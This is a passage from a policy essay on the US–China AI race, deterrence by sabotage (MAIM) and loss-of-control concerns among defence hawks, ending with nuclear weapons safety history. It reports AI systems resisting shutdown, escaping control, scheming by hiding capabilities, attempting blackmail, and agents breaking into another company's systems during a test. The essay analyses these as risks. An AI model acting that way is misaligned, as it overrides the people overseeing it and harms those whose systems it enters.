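In the game, every race has the same chance of disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner would object that a country far ahead of its rivals has room to be careful, while one in a close race doesn't. In the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies a margin of error in the dangerous period around superintelligence. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says democracies could "cash in" part of that lead by doing extra alignment work at the critical moment. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

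Dario Amodei also thinks a lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully, though his 2024 essay focused more on bargaining from strength. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

This is a serious argument, and the game can account for it. Suppose that a country with a comfortable lead could cut L to 10%, while L stays at 40% in a close race. Racing alone is then worth 3.6, which is better than mutual restraint. But if China speeds up in response, the race becomes close and is worth only 0.6 to the United States. If mutual restraint is available, the United States should race only if it is at least 80% sure that China will stay behind.

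Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to use a comfortable lead over China to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would tolerate an American project only if China thought it could win the race, in which case the United States would not have that lead. If Rendall and colleagues are right that a Chinese attack is unlikely, this problem is smaller, and the plan looks more feasible than Katzke and Futerman allow. China could still narrow the lead by stealing models or putting more money into its own.

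The leader would also have to use its lead for safety. Pausing would be hardest just when it was needed, because a pause uses up the lead and nobody can be sure how far behind the rival is. OpenAI's record is not encouraging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning far more capable AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and press reports said it had never kept the promise. OpenAI was competing with other American companies at the time, so beating China would not have removed the pressure.

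Aschenbrenner expected the government to merge the laboratories, which would deal with competition among American companies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his forecasts, found that most of his technical predictions were holding up but most of his political prescriptions had not been followed. The laboratories had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and Washington had loosened export controls. The United States therefore has much of the speed he predicted without the arrangements that were supposed to make it safe, though this could change because some of his deadlines run to the end of the decade.

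Rendall and colleagues also question whether an American government would use a lead this way. The Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment, they write. They think it unclear how the United States would establish its safety regime, since either China would have to accept American terms or the United States would have to disarm China and overthrow its government without intolerable losses.

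The argument for a lead is still a reason for a country not to hold back alone. If China were racing and would not stop, a larger American lead would probably be safer than a smaller one. But seeking a lead is much harder to defend as a reason to start a race, or to refuse an agreement that would make a race unnecessary.

### Tegmark's objections

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks the lead would be useless because AGI is much closer than any method of controlling it. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

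Tegmark gives no figure, but he considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time if companies keep scaling up quickly. In the worked example, this means that L is close to 1 and racing is worth almost nothing. He complains that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, when the problem is to stop them from wanting bad things. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other programs, and in 2024 he thought research on controlling such systems had barely begun.

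He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He would assume that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, since even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AGI. That is a good argument against secrecy, though a company might hide a plan because the plan would reveal how its models work. Some developers have since published their approaches. Google DeepMind's relies partly on future AI to help people oversee AI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so it may not satisfy him.

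Tegmark's claim that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one also now looks too strong. Americans have talked about a race for years, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They argue more cautiously that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which is enough to weaken the argument for seeking a lead.

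Tegmark wants governments to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals. He includes today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. He would keep AGI off the market, like a new drug, until its makers could show that it was safe. He wants them to show this with numbers, and sees no reason to ask less of AGI than of a jet engine, which regulators expect to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour.

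Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without a treaty first. This works if both governments agree with him about the danger. A government that puts L at 5% would see the standards as a harmful delay. A commenter on the essay suggested that the crux is whether loss of control is more likely and worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Many hawks would say it isn't, and Tegmark's case against racing will not persuade them until they change their minds about that.

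### Deterrence by sabotage

Tegmark's plan depends on self-restraint, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose relying on threats. Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that has worked for the Pentagon. Like the hawks, they see a dangerous world in which each state has to protect itself. They also expect that a state that hands AI research over to AI at full speed would probably lose control.

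They worry that competition would make governments accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In the worked example, a purely self-interested government would accept such a risk, since racing serves its interests better at any L below 25%. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

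Hendrycks and colleagues reject the commission's proposed Manhattan Project. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site, China could attack it, and many of the best researchers the project would need are Chinese citizens. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be threatened whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying.

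The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a laboratory's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

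The three think this is already the default, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and insiders could still sabotage it. They want governments to make the steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, get better at cyberattacks and allow some inspection. The standoff would postpone superintelligence, and they hope governments would use that time to agree on how to check each other's projects.

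This appeals to hawks because it treats a Chinese loss of control as a threat that America can act against. But it also requires them to accept that China may likewise act against an American project, which those who want the United States to win outright will dislike.

### Detection, escalation and thresholds

MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is building. This is plausible for now, because frontier training needs enormous data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it will last. Better algorithms and chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites, would eventually let a state train frontier models without a conspicuous data centre. Sabotage could then delay the most advanced projects but not stop the progress that makes them easier to hide.

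Better security could also undermine the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which requires that Chinese spies can still get into laboratories. Hawks and alignment researchers both want to keep those spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues want tighter security too, but mainly to stop terrorists from stealing models. A laboratory that kept out terrorists but not Chinese spies would satisfy them, but Congress seems very unlikely to fund one.

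If spying and hacking fail, a state trying to sabotage a rival's AI project is left with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is unclear how vulnerable the largest AI projects will be to hacking, but that a state-backed project might have so many AIs fixing flaws in its own software that even another state would struggle to break in. They add that even leading cyber powers have rarely done severe, targeted damage by hacking, including in wartime. A government might also bomb a data centre on a nuclear-armed rival's territory because it wrongly believed the rival was training a dangerous model there.

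The opposite problem is that a threat that dangerous may not be believed. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND among others, doubt that either superpower would go to war over a rival's computing. If Beijing agrees, it will not fear the higher steps of the escalation ladder. The threat would have to be credible enough to deter a project but not so close to execution that a mistake starts a war. Nuclear powers have lived with a similar problem for decades, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a training run that has gone too far.

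The proposal is also vague about what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect it if any rival believes the state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. The most nervous rival therefore sets the limit, and it may not say in advance where the limit is. They count defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no lasting technical solution. They are right, because a limit on computing power would soon be out of date as algorithms improved, and a limit on capability would require each side to test the other's secret models.

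Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that governments hold the beliefs MAIM requires. Both sides have to think that AI beyond some point is extremely dangerous or decisive, and each has to know that the other thinks so. They write that leaders "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They are also unsure how MAIM would affect alignment. Slowing AI development would give researchers more time, but governments under constant threat of sabotage might train their AIs to defeat adversaries and gather power, which are bad traits in a system that people may later need to switch off. They leave open whether deterrence is worth trying, and note that a race also carries a risk of nuclear war.

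Governments that disagree about L may also disagree about when to sabotage a project. A government that puts L at 40% might sabotage a reckless project even if it did not fear being conquered. One that puts it at 5% would watch the same project mainly for signs that its rival was about to win, and might wait until the AI was already helping to build its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that losing control would be likely by that point.

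## Hawks and defence analysts who warn that AGI may escape control

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, warned strategists in 2018 that a country could lose control of its own AI. Hardly anyone in Washington talked about AGI then, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had yet to give the same warning. A former Pentagon official, a vice-president of RAND and several legislators who are tough on China have since given similar warnings.

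Some of these hawks and analysts fear misaligned AI. Others fear that terrorists or foreign governments will misuse AI that works as intended, or that a few companies are gaining power without answering for the damage they do. A law written for one of these dangers may do little about the others.

### Danzig on superiority and accidents

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) accepts that the American armed forces have good reasons to want better technology than any potential enemy, but argues that having it would not make them safe. Because AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, opaque and liable to interact, Danzig expects them to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts of a system work together. Based on the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he thinks the national security establishment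 "will lose control of what it creates" a number of times.

The usual argument for superiority is that it deters enemies. Danzig replied that deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, but does nothing to prevent accidents, because they aren't deliberate.

Danzig also thought that pursuing superiority would make accidents more common. Other countries usually acquire a new military technology soon after it appears, and they may spend less on making it safe. If an AI system or a pathogen escapes from a foreign laboratory, it can harm Americans too. Danzig wrote that nobody could estimate these risks reliably, and he saw no way to stop them growing. He expected little help from the standard safeguard of keeping humans "in the loop".

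He wanted the Pentagon to put less effort into preparing for attacks and more into preparing for accidents. He also wanted engineers to plan for failure when they first design a system, since the insecurity of computer networks shows how expensive it is to add protection after everyone depends on them. Finally, he argued that the United States should help its opponents keep control of their technology, through accident reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties. This is the hardest proposal for a hawk to accept, because making Chinese weapons safer would presumably also make them more dependable.

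Danzig's argument covers escaped viruses and faulty drones and doesn't require a machine with goals of its own, so even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can accept it. But much of his advice assumes that the armed forces will survive their failures and recover. If people could not correct an AGI, they might not get a second chance, and planning for recovery would be worth much less than preventing the first failure.

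The warning was respectable from the start. At its CNAS launch, Danzig appeared with General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services. Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology programme, hosted the event. He separated the idea from science fiction, writing in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real danger was people rushing out unsafe AI because they thought they were in a race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) included losing human control among the risks of military competition in AI.

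More careful testing would help, and a Pentagon official who agreed with all of that might see it as the answer, but a system can pass its tests and still be misaligned. The coin-seeking agent passed its tests until researchers moved the coin.

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who sees one race with China and another towards superintelligence, worries that AGI could escape human control. In a talk on 31 May 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he described a system that pursues goals nobody gave it and resists being shut down. He said that once it escaped, no army could defeat it and no treaty could bind it. He also said that AGI mattered more than competition with China and that the United States had perhaps a thousand days to prepare.

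Beall distinguishes a race with China in which the United States gains by being faster from the AGI race, in which arriving first does not help a country that cannot control what it has built. He said that the AGI race with China cannot be won, "only survived", and he thinks that "conflating these races invites catastrophe".

Beall groups his policies under "protect", "promote" and "prepare". Under "protect" he wants tighter export controls, an end to research partnerships with universities tied to the Chinese military, and contingency plans in case American laboratories are attacked, including by commando raids or the assassination of researchers. The same category includes alignment research, which he wants funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commission had invoked that project six months earlier to get AGI built, whereas Beall wants a comparable effort to control it.

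"Promote" means deregulation, faster adoption of AI and armed forces that are "twice as lethal at half the cost". "Prepare" covers classified tests, early warning of foreign AGI programmes and a "grand bargain" with China through an AGI treaty. He even wants the government to plan to nationalize AGI development if it threatens the constitutional order, though he admitted that libertarians like him would hate the idea.

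When he testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP 25 days later, Beall kept the three words but asked for less. Instead of the grand bargain, he proposed that Congress consider a "narrow dialogue" if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. He still wanted a classified programme to test for loss of control, but his opening statement left out nationalization and the huge budget for alignment. He may have judged that a committee on competition with China would not listen to the full version, though its members were the legislators best placed to act on it.

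The harder problem with his plan is that both races depend on the same chips, companies and researchers. A law that helps an American laboratory sell better AI to the armed forces also helps it approach superintelligence. To win one race without losing the other, the government needs to know what separates ordinary AI from the dangerous kind.

When Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for a red line, Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system can build its own successors. This is a sensible line because people would then no longer be doing the work that lets them understand each new system. But companies may cross it gradually, as AI takes over one part of the research after another. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told a Senate hearing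 in September 2026 that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

Beall told Moran that the red line was where government had to get involved in testing and learn enough to advise Congress. He did not say developers should stop there. If the tests went badly, Congress would still have to decide whether to stop an American company while a Chinese one carried on.

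### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of RAND asked the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in March 2025 to imagine that an AI laboratory announces a new model. At the touch of a button, it can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. What would the government do? Mitre said that AGI would present five hard problems for national security:

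1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes armed forces strong, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide. History suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.
3. Empowered non-experts. A "malicious mentor" could explain to amateurs how to develop dangerous weapons.
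4. Artificial entities. AGI might act in the world as an independent power, beyond human control.
5. Instability. Countries racing for AGI might arm themselves or strike first, even if they were wrong about what it could do.

People who see AGI as a weapon hope for the first problem, and people who see it as a threat fear the fourth. Mitre's examples of the two are nearly the same machine. His wonder weapon is extremely good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences, and his artificial entity is an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and operate across computer networks. A country that built the weapon would have most of what it needed to build the entity, and alignment would largely determine which of the two it got.

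Mitre's written testimony treats the five problems as separate and does not rank them. He offered the list as a way to judge the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. Using the list makes it hard for a strategist to overlook loss of control, but a strategy could mention all five problems and still put nearly all its money into the first.

In his RAND video, Mitre said the search for a wonder weapon would involve giving AI plenty of computing power and "the right networks", and letting military operators experiment with it. Even if the operators were careful, this would give an AI more of the access that makes a severe loss of control possible. Mitre also wanted emergency plans for loss of control and for a surprise Chinese lead. These plans would help the government respond to an emergency, but someone would still have to make one less likely.

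### Senators who began with misuse

On 16 April 2024, four senators published what they called the first congressional framework on extreme AI risks. They were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the independent Angus King, and the Democrat Jack Reed, who then chaired the Armed Services Committee. Senator King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) describes him as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on cyber defence.

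Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King were concerned about misuse. In the letter that Jack Reed published (2024), they proposed that developers of the most advanced models guard against people using AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about uncontrollable AI, published its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It asked the senators to also cover AI that becomes hard to control even when well-meaning people use it.

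Romney sometimes spoke as if he had this in mind. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quotes him regretting that no American regulation restricted actions that could have "existential" consequences. But when the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, they kept to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. According to Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the bill would create a safety review office in the Commerce Department to help industry defend models against misuse by foreign adversaries and others.

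A hawk can support that without any view on misalignment. The office might still have been useful against misalignment, because officials already checking whether frontier models could help with weapons could also have tested for deception or resistance to shutdown, but only if Congress had asked them to.

### The China committee's hearing

Some members of the House China committee went further in June 2025. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced AI and endanger everyone, even if the United States managed its own well. She also asked whether any country's loss of control, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This is a concern about misalignment. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

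Nathaniel Moran treated AI as both a threat and a weapon in one question. He said AI would soon do its own research and solve problems in ways "that we can't control", then asked how the United States could best harness this ability while keeping it from China. Jack Clark replied that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Moran had asked Beall for a line the Chinese must not cross, and Beall gave him one that would apply to American systems too. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race.

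Seth Moulton, a Democrat from Massachusetts, was more worried about misuse. He wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI in warfare. He trusted Americans to follow such rules and thought the problem was China. The questions from Moolenaar, the chairman, were about chip smuggling, Cold War export controls and immigration.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what he had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He also thought that safety and speed conflict, and he asked how far safety might set America back in the race. Clark said he did not see a trade-off so far. He argued that seat belts and airbags had made people more willing to buy cars, and that safer AI would likewise help American companies sell more of it.

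Clark's comparison works best for faults that customers notice. If a chatbot keeps making things up, they can switch to another. But a misaligned model might please its customers until it did something disastrous, so sales would be a poor guide to its safety. Johnson put the same question to Thomas Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow America down. He doubted that anyone in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

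### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed much more demanding rules that September. Hawley is a China hawk who had introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut American AI off from China. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large models reach. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

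The bill covers all three kinds of danger. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and scheming, which it defines as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The list also includes foreign adversaries and terrorists using AI as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, which is closer to worries about corporate power. The sponsors' memo, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), gives two examples, loss of control and weaponization by adversaries. Axios adds that the White House was warning at the time that regulation could hurt American competition with China.

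The definition of loss of control includes any case in which an AI system deviates from rules its operators have set. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when told to write 200. Such a broad definition would help officials collect early signs of trouble, but they would need a narrower one to decide which models to stop.

The bill would not give them a test that a model has to pass, because a developer that took part and handed over what the department asked for could release its model even if the results were alarming. The release ban also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could still use a dangerous model in-house to help build the next one, which is Beall's red line. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing. It would also have to prepare options for managing superintelligence,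 "including potential nationalization".

Even so, making American companies give the government their model weights demands far more of them than anything in the 2024 framework's announced aims. A hawk who cared only about beating China would have little reason to require this, unlike one who also feared losing control.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. Legislators who had discussed loss of control as a future possibility could now cite a case.

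Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It is plainly concerned with misalignment, because it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

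A year earlier Moran had told the China committee that America could win if government would "just get out of the way" of its innovators. The bill suggests that he now sees at least one reason for government to intervene. The incident probably helped the bill get attention, but the timing does not show that it changed his mind, because he had already asked about uncontrollable AI in 2025. A kill switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and no copy of the model is running beyond the developer's reach.

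Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies blamed OpenAI for the break-in. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 7 August 2026), she objected to AI executives who talk as if their models were "forces of nature". She argued that people at OpenAI had designed the test and chosen its safeguards, so people could have prevented the break-in. She also criticised Anthropic, which had warned in June that its models were close to improving themselves and called for a temporary global pause. She asked why companies warn of human extinction while speeding up AI development, and she favoured stronger federal oversight.

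Siskind's main concern is corporate responsibility. She is right that a company should not be able to excuse itself by saying its product went rogue. But no one at OpenAI had decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face, so misalignment was part of the problem too. Better management can keep a misaligned system off the internet, but it will not by itself make the system aligned.

Hawley took up both concerns. In September he opened an investigation, called OpenAI's leadership "reckless" and asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Hawley drew on recent warnings from inside the industry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). One came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incident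 thoroughly and published a detailed report, and that the incident was a warning for the whole industry. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

At a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that this might need a new law because many criminal statutes depend on proving intent, which is difficult when an AI agent did the damage. He urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it was not careless.

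Liability would give companies a reason to test for longer, at least to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. It would protect less well against the disasters in Hubinger's estimate, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no one to sue it.

Other hawks have remained focused on the race with China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reports similar remarks from the chairman, Tim Scott. These remarks cannot show how the two men reacted to the incident, but they do show that Hawley and Nathaniel Moran do not speak for every Republican who worries about China.

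### Who would accept a slower American programme

Among politicians, the clearest support for slowing AI development comes from outside the hawkish camp. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill that goes further than any of the hawks' bills. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

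Hawley comes closest, with a bill that could delay a release and would require officials to prepare drastic measures if superintelligence looks likely. Moran would let the government stop a particular model in an emergency but has not proposed slowing other models. The 2024 senators wanted safeguards that would preserve American dominance, a goal they included in their bill's title.

Danzig wanted engineers to focus less on efficiency alone and more on surviving failures, and he would accept some loss of performance as a result. But he expected the pursuit of superiority to continue. Mitre wanted planning for loss of control to continue alongside the search for military uses.

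Beall treats the race to superintelligence differently from the rest of the AI competition with China. He told the China committee that relative speed is what matters, so America could accelerate while also slowing China down. He supported federal safety rules partly for the sake of speed, arguing that lax treatment of nuclear energy had led to an accident, which brought so much regulation that the country lost much of the industry. Near superintelligence, he would accept limits on the United States if China accepted them too and each side could verify what the other was doing, but he did not offer to slow down alone.

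At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, gave the usual reason for not pausing: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits.

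Ernst's position does not require her to think that loss of control is unlikely, because someone who is certain that China will race can fear losing control and still want America to race. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face might make Ernst more worried about AI and more willing to fund safeguards, but it would not make her want to slow down if she still believed that China would carry on.

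Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged that belief. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in a tightly controlled society. Liu does not report an answer from Ernst. Gallego makes a good point about what Beijing wants, but wanting control over AI agents does not guarantee it, and a Chinese leader might expect to keep control without slowing down. American hawks who want safety work alongside a faster programme expect much the same.

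## The nuclear always/never dilemma as a model for controlling AGI

Hawks who want a faster AI programme and firm control over what it produces have two goals that can conflict. The American armed forces have faced a similar conflict with nuclear weapons since the 1950s. A weapon must always work when the president properly orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American warheads, covers engineers' attempts to meet both demands between 1945 and 1991.

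Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained to senators why neither demand can be dropped. An enemy that thought a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. A weapon that went off by accident or was fired without orders might start a nuclear war. But reducing one danger can increase the other. A president who lets junior commanders fire without further permission makes a surprise attack less tempting but an unauthorised launch more likely.

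### How a safeguard can disable a weapon

Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any part added to prevent an accidental explosion can itself fail, which may leave the weapon a dud when someone needs it. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to fit missile warheads with environmental sensing devices, switches that close only when they detect the conditions of a real flight, such as a particular acceleration. The Army objected, reasonably, that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. If the switch worked 99 times in 100, an army that fired 200 missiles would have about two duds because of it.

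Procedures can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from above give units more reason to find work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. A weapon could be less safe under a strict rule that crews evade than under a looser rule they follow.

### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the force of the break-up carried out steps that normally required a person, such as pulling out the bombs' safety pins. Both bombs began the sequence leading towards an explosion.

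One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. Weaver writes that the accident had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch in the "safe" position, held. The other bomb fell without a working parachute and hit the ground so hard that the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts the bomb needed to explode. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later complained that the country had depended on "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Shorted wires or human error had previously left that switch enabled on bombers in flight.

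Two years before the crash, General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, had proposed scrapping the lanyards that pulled out the pins. He proposed the change for operational reasons, to suit his crews, but it would also have been safer.

Officials were slower to accept changes that required them to give something up. In the 1970s, Sandia's Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy showed them burned circuit boards to illustrate how a fire could arm a bomb. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) reports that military officials thought there was already "enough safety". Sandia's film describes the reaction of Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, as sober. Eric Schlosser's sources for his 2013 book *Command and Control* remembered Cotter saying, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

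### The dispute over locks

In late 1960 Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory visited an airbase in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American on guard what he would do if the German pilots ran to their planes to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

A permissive action link is a more dependable answer. It is a coded lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right number. President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A week earlier his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things that such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

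1. stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon
2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control
3. stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in combat
4. make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Wiesner thought the existing equipment could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable mechanically, but he accepted that a weapon would not work if its code never arrived. Headquarters could reduce that risk by giving the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, but then the weapon would be as ready as it was before the lock, and headquarters would have no more control over it.

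Schlosser recounts that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed the locks. "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," the Chiefs argued. That may be true of the device, but commanders who wanted more weapons near the front also had a political reason to accept locks. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

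Kennedy chose the widest of five options for NATO, covering American troops as well as allied ones, but his order did not cover missiles at home. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO locks top priority that March. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August officials postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that those missiles had no locking codes until 1977. He thinks control over the most destructive weapons has leaned "much more strongly toward always".

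A lock was probably easier to accept on a weapon that a foreign pilot might steal than on one in American hands. Moolenaar and Garbarino similarly ask for systematic evaluation of Chinese AI models but not American ones.

The armed forces also use a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone. Schlosser describes an early lock with a four-digit code, split so that each of two custodians knew only two digits. The rule protects well against one disturbed person but much less well against two people working together. Blair said that two Minuteman crew members could have put together a valid launch order for the entire missile force.

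### A number for "never"

The Pentagon also tried to decide how small the risk of an accident had to be. One early study assumed that Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 125 for atomic bombs and 1 in 100,000 for the far more powerful hydrogen bombs.

By 1967 a typical limit on the probability of an accidental explosion was one in a million, but officials had not specified what the limit applied to. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that this worried Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the chance that one would explode by accident was about 1 in 100, which no politician could defend.

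On 14 March 1968 Walske set two limits, both for the period before anyone launches or begins to arm the weapon:

| Conditions | Maximum chance of an accidental nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash | 1 in a million per weapon in each accident or exposure |

The limit for normal conditions reduced the combined risk for 10,000 weapons to about 1 in 100,000. The limit for accidents applies once a fire or crash has happened, so an air force cannot meet it by flying more carefully.

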